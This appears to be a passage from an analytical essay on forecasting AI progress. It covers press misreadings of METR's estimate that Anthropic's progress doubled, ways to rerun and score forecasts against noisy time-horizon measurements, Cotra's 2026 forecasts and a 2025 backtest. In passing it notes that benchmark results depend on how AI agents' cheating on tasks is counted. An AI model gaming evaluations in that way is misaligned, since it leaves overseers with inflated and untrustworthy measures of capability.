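| Infobae | yes | yes | yes | only doubts about interpretation | yes |
| Bot Mutiny | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The wire story explains the redactions at length and reports that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks, but it leaves out the numbers. Its readers therefore know that METR was unsure, but not that 1.3 would have been an unsurprising answer. The story also uses "a year ago" for METR's comparison period of 19 months. This matters a little because METR warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

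METR wrote that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but added that its understanding had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in the result. Both versions of the wire story reported instead that researchers had found there were no bottlenecks. This change is more serious for forecasting than the earlier one, because the choice between steady and compounding growth depends on whether bottlenecks exist. ETV Bharat's article did embed a post in which METR acknowledged that "we may be missing some bottlenecks".

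Other accounts repeated the numbers but changed their meaning. thezvi quotes METR's wording accurately further down, but his own summary gives the judged range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", short for confidence interval, although METR attached no level of confidence to that range. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* prints the 95% interval in full, but under a label stating that the pace of progress "has doubled". Infobae reports that the real figure could lie between 1.3 and 3, which treats those values as firm limits, when METR said only that it would not find them surprising.

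Careful wording can be brief. Mother Jones describes the pace as "very roughly, twice as fast" and notes in the same sentence that this is measured by scores on well-specified tasks. It also keeps the word "naively" when it quotes Cotra on superintelligence.

### Two statements rewritten

The wire story's opening claim could become:

METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores give a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only error in the scores. Other ways of analysing the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9. METR's team, whose members did not fully agree, would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. If the pace stays at twice the earlier rate, the next 12 months will bring as much progress as two years did before. They will bring more if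 AI's contribution keeps growing, and less if a bottleneck appears. Outsiders cannot check the central estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The first half describes the present, and the second half describes what might follow. A newspaper could summarize the estimate in one sentence as "about twice as fast, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times".

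The second statement is the AI Futures Project's view that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The brackets mark what only its authors can supply:

> We give a superhuman AI researcher a [number]% chance of arriving in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. We estimate that AI already speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, but the factor could be from [low] to [high]. Our six methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They are not independent, since one is a simplified version of another and a third extends Anthropic's own chart. The lowest plausible speed-up would move our median to [date], and the highest would move it to [date]. Our confidence is [rating] because much of the evidence for the present speed-up is not public.

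Listing the speed-up's range on one line and the dates the methods give on another lets a reader who distrusts METR's report see how much of the forecast depends on that report.

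## Checking the statement when results arrive

A forecaster who stated the starting value and the growth rule separately can check each one at the deadline. This takes some preparation, because evaluators revise old measurements and replace their tests in the meantime.

### Saving the data and settling the question

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then listed 12.0 hours after its correction of 3 March. A forecaster using 14.5 hours and a doubling time of 131 days would have expected a workmonth horizon after 462 days. With 12.0 hours and METR's newer doubling time of 129 days, the forecast becomes 490 days. Anyone who looks up the horizon now will find only the later value and won't be able to reproduce the original date.

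Forecasters should save a copy of the data and code with each forecast. METR makes this easy by publishing its analysis code, its raw data and a dated list of changes. Costa froze the data for his audit on 12 August 2026. He thinks every dated forecast should come with a fixed plan for testing it, even after the measurements change.

The forecast also needs a rule for deciding the outcome. The rule should specify the test suite and version, the success rate, how to count cheating, how to treat lower bounds, and which date counts. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a system and sometimes publishes much later, so a system released in December may not have a published horizon until January. The forecaster should also give a separate probability that there will be no usable measurement.

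### Rerunning the old forecast

To find the cause of a miss, the forecaster corrects the starting value, keeps the old growth rule and runs the forecast again. If the miss disappears, the starting value probably caused it. Otherwise, the growth rule is the most likely cause.

For example, Ajeya Cotra predicted in December 2024 that leading AI companies' annualized revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year, but it reached $30.5 billion (Cotra, 2026). The organisers of the forecasting survey had supplied the starting figure, and a friend later told her that the true one was about $6.4 billion. Applying her predicted growth factor of 3.8 to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which removes a little over half of the miss. The rest comes from revenue growing faster than she predicted, by a factor of 4.8 on the corrected figures. If the organisers also understated revenue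 for 2025, faster growth explains more of the miss than this calculation suggests.

A rerun can mislead when the starting value and the assumed growth rate were both wrong. In the invented cases below, the forecaster started from 12 hours, assumed a doubling every six months and predicted 48 hours after a year.

| Corrected starting value | Rerun with the old growth rule | Actual result | What went wrong |
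|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours | the starting value |
| 12 hours | 48 hours | 96 hours | the growth rule |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | both, but the errors cancelled |

In the last case the original forecast looks perfect, so forecasters should rerun their successful forecasts as well as their misses. A forecaster who checks only the misses will never discover that the horizon really doubled every four months.

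Corrected data can also change the doubling time the forecaster would have estimated, so a second rerun can refit the trend using only systems that existed when the forecast was made. The difference between the first and second reruns shows how much measurement error in the trend affected the forecast. Any remaining miss comes from growth that the model did not predict or from error in measuring the outcome.

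A forecast can miss just because the test suite changed. If two doublings on the old suite correspond to 2.4 on the new one, the result will be 63 hours instead of the forecast 48, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. She expected the 80th percentile to be too long for METR to measure accurately, but probably around 40 hours "in reality". That wording mixes what METR will report with what the true horizon will be.

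She started from Opus 4.5, which then had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Reaching 24 hours would take 2.3 doublings in eleven and a half months, or one every five months.

By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she notes that Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, so her forecast allowed for only one doubling in the next ten months. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein had also warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Cotra gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the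 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

Her argument depends on both the new measurement and the pace of progress. Starting from 5.3 hours, the horizon would reach 30 hours in ten months if it doubled every four months, but only 14 hours if it doubled every seven.

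Cotra also had a reason to expect faster growth on this scale. People can split a month-long project into parts much more easily than a one-hour task. If an AI agent could reliably do 80-hour tasks, it might be able to work through far larger projects piece by piece. A colleague suggested measuring how long a team, rather than one person, would need. If he is right, Cotra writes, METR's measure could start to grow faster than exponentially.

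Rerunning her January forecast suggests that revised data explain little of the error. METR's newer suite put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, which raises her median from 24 hours to 27. The correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cut recent horizons by up to 20%, and the full cut would bring the median down to 21 hours. But the interval around Opus 4.5's measurement extended to about 12 hours, and starting there would have given a median of 60 hours. An error in the starting value could explain a result of 40 hours, but hardly one above 100. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up also suggests that the error is in the growth rule.

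Measurements up to late November do not settle the matter, because her question leaves several possible answers open.

| What counts as the result | Longest 50% horizon | Place in Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite, Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | above the 20th percentile |
| Old suite, GPT-5.6 Sol, most lenient count of cheating | more than 270 hours | far above the 80th percentile |
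| Enlarged suite, GPT-6 Astra, according to press reports | about 40 hours | at the 80th percentile |

If 40 hours is correct, Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings too low, which is closer than her March guess, which was at least 1.3 doublings too high. But the March guess was about the kind of task in METR's old suite, and the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added are more open-ended. In January she had expected METR to add tasks and decided not to think "too hard" about the effect. The evidence so far suggests that her January median of 24 hours was too low, but doesn't show by how much.

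### Scoring against a noisy result

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. If the rule used the absolute difference instead, reporting 70% would give 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

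For a forecast of a time horizon, the logarithmic score works well. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both in doublings, and the result is y, then, leaving out a constant,

> score = ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Lower is again better. The first term rewards narrow forecasts and the second penalizes misses.

The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that noise in the result generally makes the score favour broader forecasts. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, describe a correction by Ferro that subtracts the variance of the measurement error, ω²:

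> corrected score = ln σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / (2σ²)

Take two forecasts with the same correct mean, and suppose that true results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The narrow forecast has that standard deviation, while the broad one has 0.9. The measurements can be off by a factor of two either way, so ω² is 0.26. The average scores are:

| Scored against | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
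|---|---|---|
| True results | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Measured results, no correction | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Measured results, corrected | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Without the correction, the worse forecast gets the better score. The correction ranks the forecasts correctly on average, but a single corrected score can still be far off.

Naveau and Bessac propose averaging the score over the true values that are plausible given the measurement, which makes scores less erratic. This requires an estimate of how the true values are distributed, made without using the measurement. For AI, that estimate would have to come from a growth model, so the score could favour forecasters who use the same model.

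It is simpler to add the measurement error to the forecast, making its standard deviation √(σ² + ω²), and then use the ordinary score. In the example, the narrow forecast then scores better, with 0.16 against 0.27. The ranking can still be wrong if the measurement error is not the same for all the forecasts.

A result that is only a lower bound needs a different score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to exceeding that bound. A normal curve fitted to Cotra's percentiles gives about a 76% chance of exceeding Mythos Preview's lower bound of 16 hours, so her forecast scores 0.28. An equally wide forecast centred on 60 hours would score 0.01, although nobody knows whether 60 hours is closer to the truth.

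### Coverage and spread

Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside the forecast intervals. If a forecaster publishes ten 80% intervals, about eight should contain the result.

Measurement error lowers the number of results that fall inside the forecast intervals. In the example above, the narrow forecast's 80% interval contains the true result 80% of the time but the measured result only 63% of the time. A reviewer who didn't allow for this would call a perfectly calibrated forecaster overconfident. The interval would have to be 43% wider to contain the measured result 80% of the time.

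Ten results are too few to judge a forecaster by. Even if the results are independent and exactly measured, 80% intervals that are correctly calibrated will contain six or fewer of the ten about 12% of the time. Intervals labeled 80% that really cover only 60% will contain eight or more about 17% of the time.

For an ensemble, the forecaster can compare the spread with the actual error. Over many forecasts, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean should roughly equal the average variance of its members plus the variance of the measurement error. Suppose an ensemble has a typical spread of 0.4 doublings, and five results are 0.9, −0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.2 doublings above its mean. The average squared error is 0.54. Subtracting the measurement variance of 0.26 leaves 0.28, or a typical error of 0.53 doublings, so the spread looks about a quarter too small.

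The five results average half a doubling above the forecasts, and that bias accounts for most of the remaining error. The forecaster should move the forecasts up before widening their ranges. If the starting values and results come from the same test, some of their errors cancel, so subtracting the full 0.26 would remove too much.

### A backtest from 2025

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and checks it against what happened next. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), using 38 AI systems and six benchmarks. They sorted the systems by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method only to the earlier groups.

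The methods based their predictions on either the computing power used in training or the release date. Some predicted benchmark scores directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo (a rating based on which of two systems' answers people prefer) or PC-1 (a single number that summarizes scores on many benchmarks). The table shows the typical forecast error in percentage points for the best systems of their time.

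| Starting from | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecasts on release date and Elo because both were public for nearly all leading systems. They made one forecast for a simple set-up and, where they had the data, another for the best available set-up. Their predictions for January 2026 had mixed results.

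| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up | Result around January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | about 81%, Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82%, or 32 of 39 tasks, for Opus 4.5 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | above 1, according to Cotra |

The forecast for the best set-up was about six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Progress on RE-Bench was also faster than predicted, though Cotra does not say whether the best systems scored above 1 on average or only on some tasks. The median forecast for reaching a score of 1 was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, wide enough to have covered almost any result.

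Both kinds of error probably contributed. The simple set-up understated what systems could already do, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with it, compared with 62% in the best public set-up. The growth model left out gains from letting systems reason for longer, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might make their forecasts too low. The backtest provided little evidence about errors a year ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months.

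### Why a few results prove little

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked AI forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022. The forecasts covered progress on three benchmarks and whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

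Both groups underestimated progress, but the four results are not independent tests of their forecasts. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four results at about one in 32,000. If one trend decided all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely result. That is still a large error, but it could come from a single mistake about the pace of AI.

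One lucky guess about the trend can produce a good record. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark and too low on revenue, while her benchmark forecasts for 2026 seemed too low within two months. To tell whether their intervals are the right width, forecasters need results from several periods and for quantities that can change independently.
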